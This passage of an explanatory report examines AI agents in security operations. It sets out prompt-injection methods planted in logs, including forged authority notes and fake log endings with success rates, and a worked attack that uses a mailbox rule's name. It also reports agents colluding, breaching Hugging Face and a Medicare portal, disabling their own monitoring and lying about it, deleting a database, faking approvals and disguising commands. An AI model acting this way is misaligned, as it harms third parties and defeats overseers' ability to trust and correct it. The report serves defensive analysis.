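Group A now has about 48 incidents from 800 investigations (eight real attacks and 40 mistakes), a rate of 6%. Group B has about four from 200 (two real attacks and two mistakes), a rate of 2%. Group A looks three times as risky even after adjusting for the number of investigations. Under the urn model, Group A would eventually receive all the investigations. To prevent this, someone has to confirm that an attack took place before the incident counts as evidence.

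This can happen without retraining the language model. The urn holds only counts, and an agent's stored cases can have the same effect. If the agent's memory returns 40 past lockouts that followed foreign logins, those cases appear to support locking the next account with a foreign login too.

Automatic action can also amplify bias through detection rules. Thurner and colleagues note that security engineers already spend time tuning rules to reduce false positives. Suppose a rule that detects new email forwarding raises 200 alerts a month, two of them from attacks, and the agent closes all 200 as false positives. An engineer who trusts the agent's records may switch off the rule, and future attacks of this kind will then raise no alert.

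These routes are plausible because many SOCs store old cases and tune their rules, but the evidence for the loop itself comes from policing, where Ensign and colleagues studied it with mathematics and simulations. Neither their work nor the studies of triage agents in the previous section measured the loop in a SOC, so they give no estimate of how strong it would be there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that poorly understood interactions between agents can produce "amplified bias" and recommend monitoring agents for signs of bias, but they give no measurements.

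### Whether an agent's bias is easier to correct

Human analysts are biased too. A tired analyst who silences a category of alerts can start the same loop, because attacks in that category disappear from the records. Supporters of agents can also argue that a consistent bias is easier to measure and correct than the varied habits of a team. A tester can give an agent thousands of pairs of alerts that differ only in the employee's country, much as the police-dispatch study did with emergency calls. A human analyst given the same test would get tired or notice its purpose.

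This is a good argument about false alarms. A standard statistical test needs about 2,300 harmless alerts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, testing both groups would cost about $500.

Missed attacks are harder to measure. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 40% takes only about 80 attacks on each group, but few SOCs have records of 160 confirmed attacks. The rest would have to stage most of them.

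Consistency also has a drawback. An agent may miss the same kind of attack every time, and so may other companies' agents that use the same model. An attacker who discovers this can keep using that kind of attack.

Measuring a bias also doesn't guarantee that a correction will work. Liu and Gao's reworded notes looked like a large improvement until the pair tested them on new functions. The bias also varied between samples. False assurances had almost no effect on qwen-plus in the first set of functions but lowered its detection by 11 points in a later one. A company correcting its agent therefore needs to test the correction on alerts not used to design it, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

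## Attackers who plant instructions in the data an agent reads

Poor searches and biased data can lead agents into accidental errors. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection, placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a way to leave the text where the agent will later read it, such as in a log entry, an email or a file.

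This attack works because the operators' instructions, the alert and the search results all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritise the operators' instructions, but the model still has to determine which sentences to follow. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the failure to separate commands from data "instruction boundary collapse".

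### Why security agents are exposed

A security agent has to read suspicious material because that is where the evidence is. Some other agents can avoid most hostile text. For example, a company could restrict a travel-booking agent to a few airlines' websites.

Attackers write much of the data that security agents read. Anyone who sends a request to a company's website chooses the address requested, the text that identifies the browser and any user name typed into the login form, and the company's software may record all three. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that planting an instruction this way takes no extra effort, since one request can carry both an attack and an instruction to overlook it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar route through error messages. When a user's input makes an application fail, the log entry typically includes that input.

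### From a planted sentence to a wrong action

The thief who logged in to the payroll account at 02:40 can also put text in the company's logs. If the logs record the names that users give their mailbox rules, the thief can give the forwarding rule a name that reads like a note from the security team that it has approved the forwarding and the alert needs no more work.

1. The agent searches the logs for the account's activity since 02:40, as it would in any investigation.
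2. The record of the new rule, including its name, enters the model's context.
3. The model now has strong evidence of theft, along with a sentence that explains it away. It takes the sentence for a colleague's note and decides that the login was legitimate.
4. The agent closes the alert, and the thief goes on reading the clerk's email.

Some models may be especially prone to this error. In Liu and Gao's experiments with code, false reassurance swayed most models more than false alarms did.

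The damage is greater if the agent can change systems. The thief could word the rule's name as a procedure for closing such cases, with a step that adds the Portuguese address to the company's list of trusted locations. If the model follows the procedure, it uses the agent's access to change a list the thief couldn't edit, and later logins from that address raise no alert.

Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy used the term for a compiler that had permission to write in the directory where the system kept its billing records. A user named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Ordinary access checks allow this because they test only whether the program has permission to make the change.

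A planted sentence can also affect later investigations. If the agent saves a note that the security team approves of forwarding rules like this one, it may read that note again when it investigates another case. Attackers can also intervene earlier by corrupting the data that developers train a model on, which is called poisoning. A poisoned detector might learn to treat one kind of attack as normal. Xu and colleagues class poisoning as a separate threat from prompt injection. Defences that inspect the agent's input do little against poisoning because the fault is already in the model.

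### Planted text in triage, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text misleads a model that reads logs but cannot act. They gave GPT-4o mini synthetic logs and asked it to do three tasks: label each log, summarise it, or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of planted text:

- **Direct orders** told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- **Forged authority** claimed to come from a security administrator or team leader who had already cleared the activity.
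- **Forged structure** imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict, as though the analysis were already complete.
- **Disguised orders** looked like encoded or system-generated text.

The experiment covered every combination of attack, task and four levels of defence, for 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious, and only the malicious logs contained the planted text.

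One of the four conditions had no defence. In the other three, the software labelled each field and the prompt warned the model that field values were untrusted data. One of these three also had a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and another restricted the model to fixed answers.

Direct orders never got a malicious log labelled harmless, though they affected up to 15% of summaries. Disguised orders failed everywhere. This is weak evidence about real encoding, because the text was readable and only had a prefix that made it look encoded. The other two attacks were much more successful:

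| Attack and task | No defence | Labels and warning | With phrase filter | With fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority: label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority: summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged authority: advice | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure: label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure: summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure: advice | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

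The model's poor judgement of ordinary logs probably does not explain these results, because the model labelled none of the malicious logs harmless when the planted text was a direct or disguised order.

In nearly all the failures behind the 96% figure for summaries, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never explicitly called the log harmless, so software that scans summaries for that word would miss nearly all of these failures. An analyst who reads the summary instead of the log might miss them too.

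Averaged over all the attacks and tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labels and a warning, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. But these averages include attacks that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would soon abandon. If the attacker always used the most successful of the four attacks on each task, the average success rate would be 68% with no defence, 26% with the phrase filter and 30% with fixed answers. These two defences would still cut the success rate by more than half, but it would be about twice the published average for the phrase filter and about two and a half times that for fixed answers.

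These rates are for single log entries. An attack that leaves three entries stays hidden only if the model mislabels all three. If the errors were independent, this would happen 31% of the time at a 68% success rate and about 4% of the time at a 33% rate. But the same wording may fool a model repeatedly, so the true figures could be higher.

The study's main limitation is that it tested only one language model, GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024 and had no tools. The logs were also synthetic. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in labelling tasks with no defences. The actual rate was zero. The study's own figures could go out of date as quickly as that earlier research did.

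### Tests on agents that can run commands

Shah's April 2026 experiment comes closer to testing an agent that can act. It tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud computing systems. Each had three tools for reading data and two for running commands, and the test software intercepted risky commands to prevent harm. The planted text mostly resembled repair instructions, such as to give an account more privileges or to download and run a program.

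Shah tested each model five times on each of the 32 planted texts. The test also included ten harmless records with no planted instructions, to measure how often the models ran risky commands without being prompted to. The table gives the share of trials in which each model ran a risky command.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Same, when told not to make fixes | Ran any risky command | Ran a risky command on harmless records |
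|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Models differ greatly, so the choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other risky commands in 19.4% of the trials with planted text and in none of those with harmless records. The planted text may have influenced it without controlling it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran risky commands about as often without an attacker as with one.

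Models sometimes helped an attack even after detecting it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed an address that would have received stolen data, but ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system. Disguising a planted order could also make it succeed. GPT-4o resisted an obvious one in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five.

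An attacker who wants an agent to take an action needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had an 8.8% chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings work consistently on a model and others never do. But an attacker can make thousands of attempts by writing to a public website's logs.

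The agents tested were cloud assistants with unusually broad tools, and Shah notes that the results are an upper bound for agents with tighter limits. The software that classed commands as risky used simple text patterns that nobody had validated. The strongest models available in late 2026 are newer than any in the test and may resist prompt injection better. Even so, the results suggest that the problem is not limited to old models.

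### Filters and attackers who adapt

Shah also ran the planted texts through commercial and open-source filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 texts, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters that inspected them detected the same texts outside the log format, so adding timestamps, service names and error codes was enough to avoid detection.

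Neither study let the attacker revise a text after it failed. Real attackers can rewrite a text until it works, and they can practise on a filter that anyone can buy or download. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks adapted to the defences got past all eight defences tested. A patient attacker would therefore probably succeed against defended systems more often than either experiment found.

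Warnings in the prompt have the same weakness. Telling the assistants not to make fixes stopped most models in Shah's test, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. A company can remove an agent's tools for making changes, but many companies want the agent to make them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

Another approach is to assume that some planted text will fool the model, and to design the agent so that the text cannot choose what happens next. Shah points to a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev that proposes designs with provable protection. One common design gives the planning and the reading to separate models. On the payroll alert, it might work like this:

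1. **The planner** receives the operators' instructions and a few facts that the detection software generated, such as the account and the time. It never sees text that an outsider could have written.
2. The planner writes the whole plan in advance. It lists the searches to run and sets a rule: if a new mailbox rule forwards email outside the company, block the account named in the alert and escalate.
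3. Ordinary software runs the searches.
4. **The reader**, a model with no tools, goes through the results and fills in a form. One question is whether any new rule forwards email outside the company, and the only permitted answers are yes and no.
5. Ordinary software checks the form and follows the plan.

The thief's planted procedure reaches the reader, which cannot run commands and has no space for them on its form. The planner can run commands through its plan, but it never receives the procedure. However persuasive the planted text is, the agent will not add the Portuguese address to the trusted list, because no step in the plan does that.

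The thief may still persuade the reader to answer "no", and then the agent takes no action and may close the alert. The design protects actions much better than verdicts, a serious limitation for triage, where the verdict is the main product. Here the company can fix the problem by having ordinary software read the forwarding address directly from its field in the log. Other questions, such as whether an email is meant to deceive its recipient, need a model to interpret text that the attacker wrote.

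Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. They would allow it to recommend inaction only when software can check that evidence. This helps most if the evidence comes from records the attacker cannot write. For example, a trip booked in the travel system should count towards closing the payroll alert, but the name of a mailbox rule should not, since an attacker can choose it.

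This design makes the agent less flexible, and the more strictly a company applies it, the more the agent resembles a playbook written by a model. The agent in the earlier example chose each search after reading the last result, but the planner has to foresee every branch. If the logs show that the thief moved on to a file server that the plan does not mention, the agent cannot follow. It has to stop and ask a person, or give the planner the new fact in some fixed form.

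Debenedetti and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). On everyday tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, an agent completed 77% with the protection and 84% without it, a modest loss for a much stronger guarantee. The loss would probably be larger in security investigations, because an investigator often cannot know what to look for until the first results arrive.

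A company can also let the model choose its actions freely but check each tool call before it runs. Shah suggests allowing reads automatically, holding changes for approval and blocking the most dangerous commands. This works even if no one detects the planted text, but it depends on well-chosen permissions and attentive reviewers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2025, an attacker tried to turn Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, against its users. According to Shah, the attacker planted a prompt in an extension for a popular code editor. The prompt told the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Amazon reported that a syntax error kept the planted code from running. The case only partly resembles the attack on the payroll alert, because the attacker hid the prompt in the software itself rather than in data the assistant read while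 working.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was far more damaging, but AI's role in it is less clear. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October put the loss at about $6.3 billion. The company published a fuller account on 3 November, which Muncaster (2026) summarises in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

In September, a software engineer at Binance went through a fake job interview and downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. One of those computers held a token for deploying software. On 29 October, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script, and Binance's wallets began sending them money.

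According to the detailed timeline in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the AI tool helped the attackers reach two developers' systems, and they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft nine days later. The article's opening is less precise, stating that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets.

Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the tool gave access to the other computers or mentions prompt injection. The attackers may have planted instructions that the tool later read. They may instead have used the engineer's account to give it ordinary commands, which would make the tool a confused deputy if it could reach computers that the engineer could not. Or they may have exploited a conventional flaw in the software around the model. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense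 in all three cases.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. The other steps were a poisoned developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal has a commercial interest in how companies interpret the attack, because Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. The published timeline supports his view of the other steps, but it doesn't show whether the attackers could have reached the two colleagues' computers without the AI tool.

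## Harmful actions that no attacker asked for

Attackers can plant instructions that make an agent harm its owner, but agents also do damage when nobody is trying to mislead them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart. They call this specification gaming, where an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

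An agent could disable the same updates because it had the facts wrong or misread a request. The table applies these three causes to a server and to the payroll alert.

| Cause | Keeping a server running | Handling the payroll alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the facts | The agent checks the wrong machine, concludes that the server has every update it needs and switches updates off | The travel system is down, so the agent finds no trip and locks out a clerk who really is in Lisbon |
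| Misread instruction | An administrator asks for no restarts until payday, and the agent switches updates off for good | An analyst asks the agent to remove the forwarding rule, and it deletes every employee's mailbox rules |
| Stated goal pursued by means the owner would refuse | The agent knows that the server needs the update, but restarts count against its target | The agent has to clear the alert queue by morning, so it switches off the detection rule that fills it |

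Different causes need different remedies. Accurate records would have prevented the lockout in Lisbon, and a more precise request would have protected the other employees' mailbox rules. Neither remedy works when an agent has the correct facts and interprets the request correctly but takes the harmful action anyway. Real cases often have more than one of these causes, and investigators have to infer them from the agent's recorded reasoning, which may be incomplete.

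### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two first-hand accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

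Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Its instructions allowed it to break in only through a specific flaw. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could download software packages from a store inside OpenAI. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

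Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages through the package store and to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and say about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over several days, the agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took credentials and obtained some private data.

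The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. By then they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scoring software would examine their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing, and they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

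That factual mistake does not explain why the agents thought it acceptable to attack another company. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved, while an internal research model powered the rest. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. The detailed counts are therefore uncertain, though OpenAI's separate account supports the main story.

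Several safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers were not running, including the filters for hacking requests and the software that monitors a model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because the company improved it with knowledge of this one.

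OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the package store, and security staff accidentally erased the messages when they rebuilt it. The staff running the response did not know what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

### Ordinary tasks with the same result

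An agent can hack a system even when its assigned task does not involve hacking. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

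The agent read program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. In its notice to the government, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the agent was in training and did not have the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

The breach took place on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but the company didn't notify the government until 10 September. It sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, where it went unread for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. In *How we will do better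 for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards did uncover the problem, but the portal's owner didn't know about the weakness for 83 days and so couldn't repair it.

The agent seems to have treated a refusal of access as an obstacle to get around. A security agent could do the same if one of its searches came back with "permission denied". The request to find out what the thief did after 02:40 does not authorize the agent to break into the mail server, but an agent that only measures its progress towards the answer may try to anyway.

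In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them later falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing internal coding work, and Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not count the incidents among its most severe.

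This looks like a misread instruction. OpenAI suggested that it might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, and *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also describes the reason as unknown. The false denial makes an innocent misreading less plausible, although models also give wrong accounts of their own actions without any apparent purpose. The case is worrying for a SOC because its job is monitoring. An agent that can tune detection rules or pause a noisy log source has the access it needs to hide its actions from the people supervising it.

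The best-known case of a coding agent damaging its user's own data is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a business application with an agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the result in public posts.

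The agent had direct access to live data, and the ban on changes existed only as text in its instructions. When asked why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had panicked after a database search came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one was right, the deletion began with the same error that led agents to dismiss attacks in ALERT-BENCH. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

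### Whether the agent knew that the target was real

Some harmful actions would have been acceptable if the agent had been right about its situation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which a test's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Commands that are a legitimate exercise against a simulated company are an intrusion when sent to a real one. All four tests came from the same outside partner and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. Anthropic then searched its other transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

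The same summer, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking challenge, with filters against misuse turned off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and that in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

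In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The AI Security Institute said that no harm resulted and described the models' behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive".

A clearer description of the test might have prevented the attack if the agent mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, but it would not have helped if the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person. Testing the model again may not show which was the case, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

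### Whether approval would have stopped the harm

Requiring human approval before an agent acts would have helped in most of these cases, but only if the requirement covered the action that caused the harm.

| Case | Could the harm be undone? | Would approval before action have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Partly. The company can replace stolen credentials but cannot take back copied data | Only if something the agents could not bypass had held their outside connections |
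| Medicare portal | Mostly. Staff can delete the test file, but the agent has already read the data | Probably, if the agent had to ask a person once a site refused it access |
| OpenAI's monitoring | The settings, yes. Activity that nobody recorded in the meantime is lost | Probably, since changes to monitoring should be rare enough for a person to read each one |
| UK test | Probably, as the maintainer had not asked for the code and could refuse it | Yes, if a person had to agree before the agent contacted any outsider |
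| Replit | Yes, by restoring the database | Yes, if software had held the deletion until Lemkin agreed |

People could not approve every command at the scale of the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The table therefore assumes approval only for certain kinds of action, which someone has to choose in advance. The Medicare agent should have stopped when the first site denied it access, but that is easier to see in hindsight than to write beforehand as a rule that wouldn't also stop an agent that had only mistyped an address.

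An approver can also share the agent's mistake. In the tests where Claude was online, the people running them believed it was offline, so someone asked to approve an attack on the "simulated" company would probably have agreed.

The Hugging Face agents had their own approval procedures, which show what can go wrong when approval doesn't come from a responsible person. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and carried on. A different agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. The procedure worked at least once, when an agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the others first and dropped the plan when one objected.

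Approval also depends on an accurate description of what the agent is about to do. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents carried out small tests of a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. The agents meant to fool the scoring software and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but an analyst who approves actions from the same record could not notice the difference. In the UK test, the agent used fake identities to put direct pressure on the reviewer, a maintainer whose agreement it needed.

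### What tests of hacking ability show about defensive agents

Most of the serious cases come from tests that are very different from normal SOC work. The testers wanted to know how much damage a model could do, so they switched off safeguards and set tasks that rewarded breaking in. At OpenAI, the agents also had very large budgets, and many had tasks with no solution. The rate of bad conduct in these tests, such as ten runs out of 122, therefore does not predict how often an agent that triages alerts would misbehave.

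OpenAI offers the only measurement of the difference. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during the same kind of hacking task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The result is encouraging, but the company's summary does not give the underlying rates. A hundredfold fall from 10% would still leave one run in a thousand, or several a day for an organisation running thousands of tasks daily.

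The tests show that current models can chain together many unauthorised steps, and that a written limit on the task does not reliably stop them. The agents at OpenAI had a clear instruction to use only one route. They discussed the instruction at length and then looked for ways around it. A company should therefore assume that an agent with broad access could use all of that access, even if it almost never does.

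The Medicare and monitoring cases and the loss of Lemkin's database are better evidence about everyday use because the tasks were ordinary, but they do not show how often such harm occurs either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of runs, which suggests that such events are very rare per run, but the search may have missed kinds of events its designers did not think to look for. Companies other than AI developers also have less reason to publish their accidents.

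OpenAI concluded from the tests that its agents had no safe way to give up on a task, and it now trains models to stop or ask when a task is broken. An agent triaging security alerts has a safe way to give up, because it can escalate an alert it can't settle. A company removes that option if it judges the agent on how few alerts it escalates. An agent that can't explain an alert is then in much the same position as one given an impossible hacking task.

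The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out letting agents lock the payroll account, and probably letting them close alerts, since a closed alert can hide an attack. The advice is a reasonable place to start because there is no good estimate of how often agents exceed their instructions in normal use, though many SOCs will find it too strict. A company that wants to go further can begin with actions it knows how to reverse.

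### Fast automation without an agent

Security software caused one of the largest computer failures in history with no AI agent involved. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent computers running its Falcon software a routine update containing data for recognising new attacks. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, found that the new data required 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

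CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Ordinary software, not an AI model, caused this failure. It ran as written on faulty data that an automatic check had passed. Its high privileges and the update's fast, simultaneous release were enough to cause the disaster. Any security agent that can change thousands of computers at once carries the same risk, however good its judgement. Releasing changes in stages limits the damage in both cases. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a random 1% of the computers that crashed and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases.

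An agent that chooses its own steps adds risks that staged release does not address. CrowdStrike's engineers could reproduce the crash and test the repair because the same data crashed the same program every time. An agent, however, may behave well on the first 1% of computers and then do something different when it meets an unexpected error on the next one. The agents at OpenAI also responded to each barrier by searching for a way past it, whereas the faulty CrowdStrike update stopped at the crash.

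Freedom to choose and power to change systems can occur separately, as they did in the read-only agent and the playbook. An agent with administrator rights on every computer has both, and a company can reduce the danger by limiting either one.

### Who is liable

When a person breaks into a computer, courts consider what that person intended. It is much less clear who is liable when an AI agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI has not yet settled this question.

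The published accounts support arguments on both sides about whether OpenAI was at fault for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages between agents in late May and resumed testing after an outage that its agents had caused. But it had tested the isolation beforehand, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Even a ruling on these facts might not settle whether an ordinary company is liable when its security agent damages a customer's or supplier's systems, because OpenAI built the model, ran the test and decided which safeguards to leave off. In a SOC, the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the company that set its permissions may be three different organisations.

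## Permissions, isolation and data protection for security agents

A company can decide beforehand which actions an agent can take and which data it can reach, even though it cannot guarantee that the agent will choose the right action. The main official guidance on this is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced its release on 1 May 2026.

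The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories, here applied to the payroll alert.

| Category | What goes wrong | Payroll alert |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | The agent can edit the list of trusted locations, and the thief gets it to do so |
| Design and configuration | The setup is weak, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | The agent can still lock the account after an analyst has closed the case |
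| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | The agent switches off a detection rule to clear its queue |
| Structural | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | One agent investigates the wrong employee, and another accepts the verdict and locks that person's account |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why | The records name an analyst, but an agent was using the analyst's password |

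The categories overlap. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the audit records. This is both a privilege risk and an accountability risk, so the categories are more useful as a checklist than as a way to sort incidents.

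### Identity and permissions

Suppose the company wants an agent that investigates alerts like the payroll login and locks the account when the evidence is clear. The quickest way to do this is to give the agent an analyst's password. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute NIST, people commonly share their credentials with agents. Afterward, no one can tell from the logs whether the analyst or the agent made a change.

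The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing it in a registry and refusing access to any unlisted agent. The company can then see which agent searched a mailbox, and it can revoke that agent's access without locking out an analyst. But an identity only establishes who made a request, so an agent with valid credentials can still lock the wrong account.

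*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, goes further by proposing a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model. Software would check this identity at every critical operation. The check would expose an attacker who had replaced the agent's program, but it would miss prompt injection such as the thief's mailbox rule, which changes only the text in the model's context and leaves the code and model the company approved unchanged.

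#### Least privilege

Under least privilege, the agent gets only the access that its task requires. For the payroll alert, the permissions might look like this:

| System | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Login and activity logs | Search one account's records for the past 30 days | Change or delete records, or pause a log source |
| Device inventory and travel record | Look up one employee | Download the whole list or edit it |
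| User accounts | Lock an ordinary account and end its sessions | Lock an administrator, unlock anyone or change permissions, including its own |
| Trusted locations and detection rules | Read them | Change them |

If the thief plants a procedure that tells the agent to add the Portuguese address to the trusted locations, the agent may try to do so, but the request fails because the agent lacks permission to make that change. The agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by acting on poor evidence and locking out a clerk who really is in Lisbon.

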